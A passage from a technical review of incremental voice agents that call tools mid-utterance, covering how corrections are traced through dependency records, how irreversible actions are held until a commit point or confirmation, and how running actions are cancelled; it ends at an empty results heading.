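On the other hand, under this rule every wrong call counts against the early start, including those that a waiting agent would also have made. A fairer comparison counts only the errors added by starting early. DeVault and colleagues' results allow this comparison for understanding. Acting early turned a completely right interpretation into a completely wrong one in 10.7% of utterances and did the reverse in 2.5%. For purchases, the waiting agent's errors also matter. An agent that calls tools on hundreds of turns that don't need them should ask for confirmation before buying anything, whether or not it waits for the user to finish.

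Even when starting now is worthwhile, waiting a little longer may be better. Suppose a wrong call costs one second, and another 0.6 seconds of speech would raise p from 0.41 to 0.6 while reducing the saving from 2 to 1.4 seconds:

start now: 0.41 × 2 − 0.59 × 1 = 0.23 s

start 0.6 seconds later: 0.6 × 1.4 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.44 s

The agent should listen to the next piece of audio and decide again, as the fully incremental Eve did.

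C differs between tools and is smaller if the agent can still cancel the action in time. A single threshold for all tools will therefore be too cautious for searches or too hasty for purchases. The probabilities also have to be reliable. Zhou and colleagues' system gave probabilities that were slightly too high, which hardly matters when a search needs a probability of only 5%. For the ticket purchase, the permitted error rate is about 1 in 1,800, and showing that an agent meets it would take roughly 5,400 independent trials without an error.

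## Tracing a correction to everything built on it

Even with a good rule for when to start, an agent will sometimes search for flights to Rome just before the user says "sorry, Milan". By then it may also have checked the user's calendar and drafted a reply. The correction makes only some of this work useless, and to tell which, the agent needs a record of what each result was based on.

Schlangen and Skantze designed such a record for dialogue systems in *A General, Abstract Model of Incremental Dialogue Processing* (2009) and published a longer journal version in 2011. They implemented the model in NUMBERS, the digit-dictation system.

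### The incremental unit model

In the model, a system is a network of modules, such as a recogniser and a parser. Each module takes incremental units from an input buffer, processes them, and puts new ones in an output buffer for the next module. An incremental unit is the smallest piece of information that triggers processing in a module. It can be a word, a detail such as "destination: Rome", or a planned action.

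Each unit has seven fields:

- an identifier that no other unit shares
- its content
- a same-level link to other units from the same module, showing for example that "Rome" follows "to"
- a "grounded in" link, which lists the units it was built from
- a confidence score
- a committed mark, which the module sets when it guarantees that it will never revoke the unit
- a list of the modules that have already processed it

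The unit "destination: Rome" is grounded in the words "to Rome", which are grounded in stretches of audio. Following these links in reverse from a word leads to everything that depends on it.

Modules perform three operations on units: update, purge and commit. In an update, a module takes in new units and builds its own output from them. A purge follows when a module revokes a unit it produced, which it does by setting the unit's confidence to a special value, such as zero. Every module that used the unit must then delete it from its internal state and revoke any output grounded in it. The modules further along do the same, so the revocation spreads through the network, provided that every module implements the purge. In a commit, a module marks a unit as final. A recogniser might commit to a word after a long silence, and later modules can then delete whatever they had saved in case the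 word changed.

### Rome and Milan

Schlangen and Skantze left speakers' self-corrections to future work, but the model can handle the flight request. The language understanding module starts the withdrawal by revoking the meaning "destination: Rome". The recogniser's word "Rome" should stay, because the user did say it. If the recogniser had misheard "Nome" as "Rome", it would revoke the word itself, and the destination would then be revoked too.

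Suppose that by point 3, "Find a flight to Rome on June 1", the agent has looked up the user's home airport, checked the calendar, searched for flights and drafted a reply. The two corrections then have these effects:

| Unit | Built from | After "sorry, Milan" | After "on June 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| action: find a flight | "Find a flight" | stays | stays |
| destination: Rome | "to Rome" | revoked | |
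| date: June 1 | "on June 1" | stays | revoked |
| home airport | action | stays | stays |
| calendar for June 1 | date | stays | revoked |
| flights to Rome, June 1 | action, destination, date, home airport | revoked | |
| draft reply | calendar, flights | revoked | |
| destination: Milan | "Milan" | added | stays |
| flights to Milan, June 1 | action, new destination, date, home airport | added | revoked |

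After the second correction, the agent checks the calendar for June 3 and repeats the flight search, but it doesn't need to look up the home airport again.

This works only if the links are complete. Suppose the user lives near two airports and the agent picked the one with flights to Rome. If it recorded that this choice depended only on the action, and not on the destination, it would keep the same airport when the destination changed to Milan, even though that airport might have no flights there.

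The recogniser's commit to "Rome" covers only the word. The destination grounded in it stays open to revision.

### When the action has already happened

Commits can also travel backwards through the network. If the agent says "Looking at flights to Rome", it has publicly acted on that destination, and the model can represent this as a commit on the units the remark was based on. If the user then says "sorry, Milan", a revocation coming from the other direction conflicts with that commit. Schlangen and Skantze single out this conflict and suggest that the system correct itself openly, since clearing its internal state can't take back the remark.

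A recogniser marks a word as committed when it predicts that the word won't change, whereas a synthesiser marks a remark as committed because it has already been spoken. A booking tool would also use the mark for something that has already happened. If an agent books a ticket to Rome and deletes everything about Rome from its memory when the user corrects the destination, the user still has the ticket and the agent has lost the information it needs to cancel it.

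Buß and Schlangen (2011), in *DIUM*, considered three ways to deal with the clash. One is to delay output until revisions are rare. They estimated that this takes about 800 ms, longer than the roughly 700 ms of silence that many systems wait for anyway. That estimate may be too pessimistic, since Baumann and colleagues removed most revisions in less than half that time by delaying each edit. Buß and Schlangen's stronger objection is that there is no limit to how much later speech may be needed to settle an earlier guess. Delaying the recogniser's output also doesn't help when the user changes a word that it heard correctly.

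Another option is to undo the output silently, for example by removing a highlight from a screen. Buß and Schlangen did this in an earlier system. But the user may have seen the highlight and may ask about it, and a system that has returned to its earlier state has no record of having shown it.

They therefore built DIUM, a dialogue manager that keeps a record of the clash. Its plan for the conversation is a graph of topics with empty slots, such as "origin: city?". In their example, the user says "from Hamburg" and DIUM goes through these steps:

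1. It links the city slot to the recognised "Hamburg" and plans to confirm the city.
2. The screen highlights Hamburg, which commits the confirmation.
3. The recogniser revokes "Hamburg", so DIUM removes the link and the slot is empty again.
4. DIUM checks whether any committed output rested on the revoked input, and finds the highlight.
5. It adds an "undo" action to its plan. The system removes the highlight immediately and apologises once it has the turn.

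If the confirmation had still been waiting at step 4, DIUM would simply have revoked it. The check therefore separates plans the system can drop quietly from actions that need a repair.

Buß and Schlangen ran DIUM in a small travel system and adapted it to a puzzle game. They didn't test it against the alternatives, and they left open which form of "undo" is best. According to Kennington and colleagues, nobody has pursued this research since, apart from a 2021 sketch that extends the idea to robots.

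### What NUMBERS tested

NUMBERS tested the design as a whole. All of its components were incremental, and it implemented purges and commits in full. To keep things manageable, it passed on only one hypothesis at a time. Its components committed at different moments:

| Component | Commits to | When |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | words | after 2 seconds of silence |
| Parser | a group of digits, or another complete meaning | after three more words that don't belong to it |
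| Discourse model | its record of the conversation | up to the first unit that is still uncommitted |
| Synthesiser | what the system said | once it has played the audio |

Every component could start work without waiting for these commits, which made the 200 ms responses possible. NUMBERS timed its replies using the pitch of the last digit. A rising pitch suggested that more digits would follow, so NUMBERS acknowledged the group at once. After a falling pitch, it could wait for 500 ms of silence and revoke the planned reply if the user went on. On recorded dialogues, pitch alone distinguished the two cases 81% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common one.

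To handle revisions, the parser saved a copy of its analysis after every word. When the recogniser replaced "four" with "forty", the parser could go back to the copy from before "four" and continue from there.

Skantze and Schlangen had eight users compare NUMBERS with a version that waited for the whole number. NUMBERS won by a preference score of 9 to 1, which is weaker evidence than it looks because each user could give up to two points to the version they liked better. At most seven users preferred NUMBERS, and one preferred the other version. If users had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

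Users also rated each dialogue on four questions. The only significant difference was that they rated NUMBERS as more human-like in successful dialogues (5.2 out of 6, compared with 4.5). Ratings of responsiveness didn't differ significantly, which is surprising for a system built to respond quickly.

The test gives little evidence about revision itself, because the two versions differed in too many ways. The version that waited asked for the whole number, read it back, and made the user start again after any error. NUMBERS took the number in small groups and could ask about one group at a time. The evaluation didn't measure how many units NUMBERS revoked or how many errors this prevented, and it didn't include a version that responded early but didn't revise.

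The task in NUMBERS was also simple. The system's grammar covered little more than number words and feedback such as "no", and all its actions were spoken remarks. In the sample dialogue, the user makes the correction in a new turn ("no, six eight four") after the system has read back a wrong digit, not in the middle of a request. The experiment shows that a complete system can revise its guesses live without completing significantly fewer tasks, but it didn't test whether dependency links make an agent with tools safer.

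### Recomputing everything at each word

A system can also do without links inside a module if it reprocesses the sentence from the start at each new word, as developers commonly do with language models. After "Milan", the new reading replaces the old one. Kennington and colleagues call such systems restart-incremental. They call systems that keep a running state and add each word to it update-incremental.

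Almost any existing component can restart, but restarting repeats work. The flight request has 13 words, so restarting at each word means processing 1 + 2 + … + 13 = 91 words instead of 13. A language model can avoid much of this repetition by reusing its calculations for the unchanged beginning, as long as words are only added at the end.

Rafla and Kennington (2019), in *Incrementalizing RASA's Open-Source Natural Language Understanding Pipeline*, tried both approaches in RASA, a toolkit for interpreting requests to chatbots. The restarting version recognised the type of request with an F-score of 0.93, the same as on whole sentences. The updating version scored 0.36, compared with 0.37 on whole sentences. It scored much lower than the restarting version because its underlying model was designed to identify physical objects, so the gap doesn't show which approach is better.

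To test revocation, Rafla and Kennington inserted random wrong words at a rate of 40% and then revoked them. The final output was supposed to be the same as if the wrong words had never appeared, and the scores suggest that it was. But no tool had acted on the wrong words before they were revoked, so the test doesn't cover the harder problem of correcting actions already taken.

There is also a compromise between restarting and updating. Lison and Kennington, in *Incremental Processing for Neural Conversation Models*, adapted a recurrent neural network, which summarises everything it has read so far in a list of numbers called a state vector. Their system stores the vector after each word until another module commits to that word. If the recogniser revokes a word, the system returns to the vector from before it. The network also gives uncertain words less influence. If p is the probability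 that the new word is right, then

new state = p × (state after reading the word) + (1 − p) × (old state)

In a test on 1,045 utterances in which people described one of 15 puzzle pieces, the system picked the right piece 67% of the time with Google's streaming recogniser and 87% with manual transcripts.

Restoring a saved state undoes everything that came after it, whereas following dependency links undoes only what was built on the corrected input. If the recogniser revokes "Rome" after the user has said "on June 1", returning to the state before "Rome" also discards the date, which the system then has to process again. An agent that rolled back its tool results in the same way would lose a calendar check that was still valid.

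Restarting has a similar problem, because the new reading gives the right city but doesn't show which earlier searches used the wrong one. If the agent runs the whole request again, it may repeat a booking. Schlangen and Skantze suggest wrapping a component that restarts in a module that compares its new output with the previous one and passes on only the differences. If the city has changed but the date hasn't, the module passes on only the new city, and the agent can follow the links between modules to find the results it has to discard. An agent can therefore restart its language understanding at every word and still keep links for everything that follows.

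### Editing a graph of past computations

*Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (Bufe, Burkett and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft agent that translates each user turn into a small program and stores it as a graph. Each node is a function call or a value, and arrows connect it to the inputs it needs. A correction is also a program. It calls an operator named "revise" and specifies which earlier computation to change, which part of it to replace, and what to put there.

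In one of their examples, a user asks, "What time on Tuesday is my planning meeting?" and then says, "Sorry, I meant all-hands." The operator copies the first computation and replaces the name of the meeting. The copy still looks on Tuesday and returns a start time, although the user didn't repeat the day or ask for the time again. For the flight request, the correction would mean "replace the city in the last search with Milan", and the new search would reuse the old date.

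Unlike a purge, this revision deletes nothing. The search for Rome stays in the graph, so the agent can still answer if the user asks, "How much was the Rome flight?" But the agent has to keep track of which search is current.

The graph also handles two kinds of change that "grounded in" links can miss. One is a condition the user adds late. When the user in the earlier example mentions a $50 budget after the agent has put a coffee maker in the cart, nothing the agent heard before has become false, so no unit is revoked. The dataflow graph represents an argument the user hasn't given as a node with a missing value. A later phrase can replace that node, as "What about tomorrow?" adds a date to "When is lunch?" An agent could treat the budget as a missing value from the start, and a search that depended on it would need to run again once the user gave the budget.

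The other kind is a conflict between details. If a meeting runs from 3:00 to 3:30 and the user says "make it 45 minutes", the start and end times can't both stay. Neither time was built from the old length, so a purge wouldn't remove either. Bufe and colleagues use a version of the operator that loosens earlier constraints until the request is possible again.

To measure the benefit, they collected 41,517 dialogues about calendars, weather, places and people. They trained the same type of model twice, once with special operators for revising and for referring back, and once with those operators written out as full programs. The share of exactly correct programs on the test set was:

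| Turns | With the operators | Written out in full |
|---|---|---|
| All (21,224) | 66.5% | 60.6% |
| Those that revise an earlier request (3,315) | 56.5% | 47.4% |

The operators helped most where the agent had to use earlier turns, but it still got 43.5% of the revisions wrong by this strict measure. Bufe and colleagues examined 100 errors by hand and found that 15 were acceptable readings of the request. But even a perfect graph doesn't help if the agent misidentifies the part the user wants to change. In "from Paris to Rome, sorry, Milan", an instruction to replace "a city" would match both Paris and Rome.

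These revisions apply only to complete turns. Zhou and colleagues' system predicts a program after every word, so an agent built on it could also revise mid-sentence by comparing successive programs and rerunning only the calls whose inputs have changed.

Copying a computation also doesn't undo what the original did in the world. In a sample dialogue, the agent avoids this problem by showing the user a draft calendar event, so that revisions affect only the draft until the user confirms it. The user adds a location and asks about the weather and traffic before saying "Book that please".

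### Toolkits and language-model agents

Schlangen, Baumann and colleagues (2010), in *Middleware for Incremental Processing in Conversational Agents*, describe three early toolkits based on the incremental unit model. Each handles revisions differently:

- Bielefeld's toolkit shares units between modules, so any module can change a unit and the others receive a notification. Units can also expire after a set time. CITEC, a research centre in Bielefeld, later released a second version under the name IPAACA.
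- InproTK, from Potsdam, sends each module both its complete current input and the latest changes. The receiving module can then restart or update, whichever suits it. A unit can also follow its links down to the audio it came from.
- Jindigo, from Stockholm, never alters a unit. It numbers the positions between units, and a revocation is an instruction to go back to an earlier position. This is fast, but like the saved state vectors it goes back in time instead of following dependencies.

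Retico, written in Python, is the main toolkit still in development. *Towards an Extensible Benchmark for Spoken Dialogue with Social Robots* (Kennington, Mead and colleagues, 2026) reports that Retico now works with several robots and with language models and agents from Hugging Face.

Retico's units can be marked "committed" or "revoked", and its modules exchange messages to add, update, revoke or commit them. But each unit's "grounded in" field refers to only one other unit, according to the *Fundamentals* page of retico's documentation, whereas the model allows a list. A flight search depends on at least a city and a date, so a developer would have to store any further links separately. Retico also cuts off chains of links beyond a maximum depth, so an agent may be unable to trace an old booking back to the words it was based on. Developers write the code that handles each module's incoming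 messages, so a revocation spreads only as far as that code passes it on.

Language models don't keep such a record themselves. Kennington and colleagues point out that a program can pause or interrupt a model's output, but new input can't change what the model has already written. Some research models can revise their output. One they cite, TAPIR, learned when to revise its labels for a sentence and did better on incremental measures than standard models that restarted at every word. But TAPIR revises its own labels, not the tool calls an agent has based on them.

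A typical language-model agent keeps a single chronological log of the user's words, its tool calls and their results. The log records that a search had "Rome" as its destination, so a program can find that search. It doesn't record that the agent chose the home airport because of Rome, or which sentence of a draft reply came from which result.

A developer can keep this information outside the model by giving every detail of the request a version number. Suppose the first search used version 1 of both the destination and the date. When "Milan" becomes version 2 of the destination, the search is out of date, but the calendar check is still valid because it used only the date. Before the agent uses any result, the program checks that the versions used to produce it are all current. If one tool call used the result of another, the program has to record that link too.

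The program also has to remove outdated results from the text the model reads. If the flights to Rome are still there when the model writes its reply, the model may use them even though the program has marked them as revoked. A few answers in the tests of *Heartbeat Thinking* similarly relied on wrong or outdated results.

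## Holding back actions that cannot be undone

If an agent acts early and the user then corrects the destination, the agent can discard a flight search but can't undo a ticket purchase. The simplest protection is to let read-only tools run early and hold every state-changing tool until the request is complete.

While the user is talking, the agent can still choose the booking tool, fill in the city and date, and change any of these as it hears more. Only sending the call has to wait.

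### Numbered calls and a commit point

*Speculative Interaction Agents*, published in May 2026 by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, implements this rule in a working system. A language model receives the user's words as text, a few at a time, with a marker on the last piece. At each step the model writes some reasoning, then either calls a tool, pauses until something new arrives, or answers. The surrounding program rejects any answer that comes before the last piece of the request.

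Each tool call has a number, starting from 1, so results can be matched to their calls even if they arrive out of order. The model can replace a call by making a new one with the same number, or cancel it by giving its number in a "remove" command. To help the model keep track, the program lists the active calls whenever the model makes a call or receives more of the request.

A flight booking might go like this:

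| Latest words | Call 1: check calendar (read-only) | Call 2: book flight (state-changing) |
|---|---|---|
| "Book a flight to Rome on June 1" | runs for June 1 | held: Rome, June 1 |
| "sorry, Milan" | no change | replaced, held: Milan, June 1 |
| "on June 3" | replaced, runs for June 3 | replaced, held: Milan, June 3 |
| (endpoint, then the model pauses) | finished | runs: Milan, June 3 |

If the model replaces or removes a held call, the old version never runs. If it replaces or removes a lookup that has already run, the program discards the result, tells the model the result won't arrive, and cancels any other calls that depended on it. But the program does this only for results that haven't yet been added to the model's text. If the calendar for June 1 is already there, the design has no step for removing it.

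Held calls start at the "commit point", which requires two conditions:

- The last piece of the request has arrived.
- The model has either made a call with a higher number than any before it, or paused. Both are signs that it has finished editing its earlier calls.

Every held call then starts as soon as the results it depends on are ready.

The idea comes from computer processors, which often start on instructions before it is clear whether the program will need them. A processor can read from memory early because it can discard the result. It keeps writes in a buffer, and they take effect only when the instruction commits. If the program turns out not to need the instruction, the processor drops them.

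The comparison does not hold at the commit. A processor can eventually determine for certain whether its guess was right, but the agent's first condition depends on an endpoint, which is another guess. If the user pauses after "Rome on June 1" and the system takes the pause for the end of the turn, it can book the ticket to Rome just as an unprotected agent would.

The second condition depends on the model making its edits in the right order. Suppose the user's last words are "sorry, Milan", and the model adds call 3, a weather lookup for Milan, before it corrects the booking. Call 3 has the highest number so far, so the system sends the booking for Rome. The paper says sensitive tools wait "until we have ensured their arguments are correct", but the commit point only shows that the user seems to have stopped talking and the model seems to have stopped editing.

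### Clean requests and natural ones

The developers compared their system with a version that waited for the whole request. They tested both on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several searches but no actions that must be held back, and on TinyAgent, a set of tasks for a personal assistant on a laptop, where some tools change state. They also recorded 177 natural spoken requests for the TinyAgent tools.

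| Model | Requests | Accuracy: waiting | Accuracy: early | Delay: waiting | Delay: early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime 1.5 | HotpotQA | 71.6% | 71.0% | 4.5 s | 3.6 s |
| | TinyAgent | 54.9% | 53.2% | 7.6 s | 4.4 s |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HotpotQA | 68.6% | 67.5% | 2.7 s | 1.2 s |
| | TinyAgent | 65.6% | 62.1% | 4.1 s | 2.5 s |
| | Natural | 22.0% | 13.6% | 9.3 s | 14.3 s |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HotpotQA | 70.4% | 68.7% | 2.3 s | 1.1 s |
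| | TinyAgent | 66.8% | 65.2% | 5.0 s | 2.5 s |
| | Natural | 19.2% | 15.3% | 5.6 s | 9.3 s |

On the first two sets, the early version was 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast and lost 0.6 to 3.5 points of accuracy. OpenAI's model needed only a few examples in its instructions. The two small models, with about 3 billion parameters each, needed training on requests that arrived in pieces. After ordinary training on complete requests, their accuracy on TinyAgent in the early version was only 11 to 14%. In a tenth of the training examples with requests in pieces, the model first made a wrong call and then fixed it.

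These test conditions were easy. The requests were written sentences, and a speech synthesiser supplied only the timing of the words, so the model always received the correct text. The TinyAgent tools were simulated and took between half a second and a second. The developers scored the final answer or state, which hides wrong lookups made along the way.

For the natural requests, 24 people connected with the project made up tasks and spoke them aloud, with fillers, repetitions and changes of mind. A commercial recogniser transcribed the recordings, and the developers corrected the transcripts only minimally. They dropped 101 of the 278 recordings because the requests were incoherent or impossible to carry out.

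On these requests, the early versions of both small models were slower and less accurate than the waiting versions. *Speculative Interaction Agents* attributes the extra delay to the models repeating actions. This repetition could also be a safety problem, because the commit point releases all the held calls and the rule doesn't check for duplicates. If the model has written the same "send message" call under two numbers, the message could go out twice.

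The sample is small. The number of requests Qwen got right fell from 39 to 24, which is probably a real difference, but Llama's fell only from 34 to 27, which could be chance. The delays are averages over ten requests.

Natural speech lowered scores far more than starting early did. The versions that waited for the complete request scored about 66% on TinyAgent but only about 20% on natural speech. The small models struggled with these spoken requests, and so did GPT-5.2. It wrote the first draft of each reference answer from the full transcript, and a panel of three language models judged 114 of the 278 drafts wrong and only 59 acceptable.

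The reference answers may also be flawed. The panel's instructions required a corrected plan to include "all initial tool calls even when the user changes their mind". If the final answers follow this rule for state-changing tools, an agent that correctly dropped an action the user had withdrawn would lose the point. This would lower the scores of both versions.

A speedup measured on clean text is weak evidence of a speedup on natural speech, where early calls can even make the agent slower. Clean requests rarely require the model to edit a call, which is the hard part of this design. There are no results for OpenAI's model on the natural requests, and a stronger model may well keep its speed advantage there. To find out, a developer would have to run the same model with and without early calls on recordings of spontaneous requests.

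### Which tools are safe to run early

The protection also depends on the tools' labels. The Berkeley developers sorted the tools by hand into read-only and state-changing. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* describes early calls that are web searches on topics such as weather, places and exchange rates, which are among the least harmful tool calls. Many other tools are harder to classify.

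*Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) describes a design in which a small model guesses which tools a larger model will call and runs them in advance, but only if they use few resources as well as being stateless. A stateless tool neither changes stored information nor depends on it. Even reading a calendar may not qualify, since the entries may change between the early lookup and the reply.

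*SPECMEM* (2026) relaxes the rule in the other direction. It gives every tool a "safe to speculate" flag, which can be true even for a tool that changes state if the system can buffer the effect or compensate for it afterwards. The flag is false for anything irreversible, even if repeating the call would do no further harm. The paper also considers running an unsafe tool early when confidence is high enough, but calls this "plausible but insufficient". The ticket purchase discussed earlier shows why, since it needed a precision of 99.94%.

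Here are some cases in which "read-only" and "safe" come apart:

| Tool | What an unwanted call can leave behind | Before the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Free flight search | nothing | run |
| Paid database lookup | a charge for each query | run only if the charge is trivial |
| Search for a clinic | a record of the search at an outside company | hold, or search only on the device |
| Fare quote that reserves a seat | a seat nobody else can buy until the hold expires | hold |
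| Any search with a rate limit | less quota for the search the user really wants | run, but cap the number |
| Saving a draft email | a draft that the agent can delete | run |
| Sending an email | a message in someone's inbox | hold |

Privacy needs particular care because an early call may send an outside company words that the user was about to take back or that were meant for someone else in the room. Even if the agent discards the results of a search, the company still has the query.

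One label per tool may also be too coarse. A general database tool can read a record with one command and delete a table with another, so its label has to depend on the arguments. *SPECMEM* acknowledges that in some cases the label depends on the call.

Developers can label a small set of tools by hand. With hundreds of tools, some labels will be wrong, and others will become wrong when a supplier changes what a tool does. Wrongly holding a lookup makes the user wait a little longer, but wrongly marking a booking tool as safe lets the agent book something before the user has finished. New and unlabelled tools should therefore be held by default.

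State-changing tools that an agent can still cancel for a short time, the subject of *RASSG*, fall between the two groups.

### Asking the user first

The Berkeley system waits for a "final confirmation signal", which only indicates that the request has ended. The system does not ask the user whether the booking is right. Spoken dialogue systems have asked that question since at least the early 1990s, either explicitly or implicitly. An explicit confirmation is a separate question, such as "Shall I book Milan?" An implicit confirmation repeats the value while asking the next question, as in "Booking Milan, for which day?"

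Danieli and Gerbino, in *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, compared explicit and implicit confirmation in a telephone service for Italian train times. The explicit version confirmed details with yes/no questions. In one call to the implicit version, the user asked to travel from Milano to Roma, but the recogniser returned "Merano" instead of "Milano". The system asked, "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Roma?" The caller replied that they wanted to leave from Milano in the evening, correcting the city and giving the time in one turn.

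They ran two trials in 1993, the first with 20 people who had never used such a service and the second with 15 members of their own research centre:

| | First trial: explicit | First trial: implicit | Second trial: explicit | Second trial: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callers who got the right information | 77.6% | 51.0% | 96.6% | 83.3% |
| Average number of turns | 20 | 11 | 21 | 11 |
| Average length of call | 5 min 15 s | 3 min 20 s | 5 min 9 s | 2 min 59 s |
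| Turns spent on corrections | 10% | 27% | 9.5% | 15% |

Calls to the version with explicit confirmation succeeded more often but were much longer. The versions also differed in other ways that affected these results. The explicit version answered questions about services such as sleeping cars, which made calls longer, and the implicit version gave up after three failed requests to repeat something, which made success less likely.

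If everyone whose call failed rang again with the same chance of success, the time per successful enquiry would be the average call length divided by the success rate. In the first trial, this is 6.8 minutes with explicit confirmation and 6.5 with implicit, so the extra questions add little time overall. In the second, it is 5.3 minutes with explicit confirmation and 3.6 with implicit. The recogniser got 52% of words right in the first trial and 60% in the second, and the callers in the second were more cooperative. Explicit confirmation therefore seems to save about as much time as it takes when misunderstandings are frequent. The case for it is stronger for bookings, because a failed call may leave the user with the wrong ticket.

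### What people answer

A confirmation question is useful only if the agent understands the answer. *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) analyzes 120 conversations with two Dutch train information systems. When an explicit confirmation question contained a mistake, only 57% of the answers included "no" or similar. Many people just gave the right value, and 6% of the answers included a "yes", as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel".

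The absence of a "yes" was a much better sign of a mistake. Users left out the "yes" after 94% of the mistakes, and 88% of the answers without a "yes" followed a mistake. An agent should therefore book only after a clear "yes", even if the user hasn't objected.

Mistakes in implicit confirmations took more effort to correct. The average answer grew from 3.2 words to 7.1, compared with 1.7 to 3.4 after explicit questions, and 10% of users said nothing. These figures come from only 29 mistaken implicit confirmations. Krahmer and colleagues also left out cases in which users accepted a wrong value, so the 94% is somewhat too favourable.

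They suggest starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit questions when there are signs of trouble. Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg (2004), in *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling*, found a similar pattern in users' preferences. Users preferred a single confirmation at the end when nothing went wrong, but explicit confirmation after an error.

Litman and Pan, in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, let users switch the system's confirmation strategy themselves. Twenty people each carried out four tasks with a train timetable system, and half of them could say "change strategy" at any time. Users with this command succeeded in 80% of their tasks, compared with 55% for the rest. The command also changed how far the system led the conversation, so the difference can't be attributed to confirmation alone.

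### When a question is worth the delay

Whether a system should accept what it heard or check it first depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, calculates from dialogue data when to do each, taking into account the dialogue's efficiency and the consequences of failure.

A simplified version is enough for an agent with tools. Let q be the probability that the held call is wrong, r the share of mistakes that the question catches, C the cost of a mistake in seconds of waiting, and D the time taken by the question and its answer. Asking is worthwhile if

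q × r × C > D

Suppose r is 0.94, as in the Dutch study, and the exchange takes 4 seconds. If a wrong ticket is as bad as an hour of waiting, the agent should ask whenever q is above 4 / (0.94 × 3,600), or about 0.12%. No agent described so far is that reliable, so all of them should ask before buying. If a wrong thermostat setting is only as bad as 10 seconds of waiting, asking is worthwhile only when q is above 43%, so the agent should just change the temperature and let the user correct it.

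Implicit confirmation adds less delay, but it only works when the agent has another question to ask. "Booking Milan, for which day?" confirms the city while asking for the day. Once the user has given the day, the agent has no further question in which to repeat it, so this last detail goes unchecked unless the agent adds an explicit question. In the flight request, the last detail is the date, which the user has just corrected.

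For longer tasks, a single check at the end may come too late. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) studied agents that carry out tasks in many steps, and found that confirming along the way took less total time than checking once at the end, with the largest saving when the agent had made an early mistake. An agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car should confirm the city before it looks for hotels. Users can't reliably judge which tasks need checking. Many thought filling a shopping cart was trivial, although the agents often failed at it.

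Explicit confirmation also limits the harm when the commit point comes too early. If the system wrongly decides that the user has finished after "Rome on June 1" and asks "Shall I book Rome for June 1?", it interrupts the user but doesn't buy anything. Read-only tools can keep running while the user answers, which hides part of the delay.

The agent then has to be as careful not to act too early on the answer as on the request. If it ended the turn immediately after a "yes", as Raux and Eskenazi's turn-taking rule could, it would miss the second half of "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel". The agent also has to ignore a "yes" or "ok" spoken before it has finished the question, like those that finalized some of the freight agreements.

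## Cancelling an action that is already running

The Berkeley system holds every state-changing tool call until the request seems complete, even though many of these actions don't take effect immediately. An email program may wait ten seconds before sending a message, and a shop may accept cancellations until it packs the order. An agent can start such an action early if there is still time to cancel it when the user makes a correction, such as "sorry, Milan".

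*RASSG*, published in October 2026 by two researchers at Beihang University, describes a controller for these actions. The controller uses one rule to launch a call and another to decide whether it may continue.

### The irreversible deadline

The last moment for a successful cancellation depends on four times:

- s, when the tool began its work
- c, when the current version of the arguments took effect, either at launch or at a later update
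- ℓ, how long the tool needs to run
- w, how long after c the agent can still cancel

The irreversible deadline b is then

b = min(c + w, max(c, s + ℓ))

So the deadline is when the cancellation window closes or the tool finishes, whichever is earlier. The inner "max" only stops the deadline from falling before c.

Suppose a booking tool takes 5 seconds and accepts cancellations for 3. If the agent launches it for Rome at 0 seconds, the deadline is min(3, 5) = 3 seconds. If the correction to Milan reaches the tool at 2 seconds and the tool can keep its work so far, s stays at 0 and c becomes 2. The new deadline is min(2 + 3, 0 + 5) = 5 seconds, and the tool still finishes at 5. A tool that had to start again would have the same deadline but finish at 7.

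If "Milan" doesn't arrive until 4 seconds, the Rome booking will already have taken effect. The agent can make a second booking, but the first still counts as a stale execution.

### From launch to cancellation

In the experiments, the recogniser produces a new result for every 0.96 seconds of speech, and a parser extracts the arguments from it. The agent then goes through these steps:

1. It launches the tool when three successive results give identical arguments. This is the agreement rule for transcripts, applied to the values in the request. Once the final transcript has arrived, a single reading is enough.
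2. While the tool runs, a small neural network keeps estimating the probability p that the arguments will prove wrong.
3. If new arguments arrive, the agent sends them to the tool as an update. The tool keeps its progress if it acknowledges the update before the deadline.
4. If no new arguments have arrived by the last useful moment, the agent compares the cost of continuing with the cost of cancelling.

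Three results span about 1.9 seconds, so a user who says "sorry, Milan" right after "June 1" would usually prevent the Rome call from launching. If the correction comes after the launch, the system has to cancel the call.

The network's inputs are the transcript so far, the history of parsed arguments, the recogniser's confidence, pauses, and how long the current arguments have gone unchanged, among others. It divides the probability among these outcomes: a correction is already under way, one will come in one of eight future intervals, one will come after those intervals, the arguments are wrong and will stay wrong, or they are right and will stay right. The sum for all outcomes except the last is p, which can therefore rise when the user says "sorry", before the agent knows the new city.

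The agent cancels if

C_stale × p > C_cancel + β × g × (1 − p)

Here C_stale is the penalty for a stale execution, C_cancel the penalty for cancelling, β the penalty for each second of delay, and g the seconds of progress that cancelling would throw away. The left side is the expected penalty for letting the call run. The right side is the penalty for cancelling plus the penalty for the lost progress, with the latter weighted by the probability that the arguments were right.

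With invented costs of 10 for a stale execution, 1 for a cancellation and 0.5 per second of delay, and with two seconds of progress, the rule becomes

10p > 1 + 0.5 × 2 × (1 − p), so 11p > 2 and p > 0.18

The agent cancels if the chance of an error is above about 18%. With six seconds of progress, the threshold rises to 31%. If a wrong ticket again counts as an hour of waiting, and cancelling takes one second and loses two seconds of progress, the threshold is 0.08%, so the agent would cancel almost every early purchase.

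The agent applies this rule as late as it can, because cancelling discards progress that a replacement might still use. Let d be the time of a decision, Δ the interval between decisions and κ the time the tool needs to acknowledge a cancellation. The last useful decision is the one for which

d + κ ≤ b < d + Δ + κ

In the simulation, Δ is 0.32 seconds and κ is 0.02, so with a 3-second deadline the decision falls between 2.66 and 2.98 seconds.

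### Results on synthetic speech

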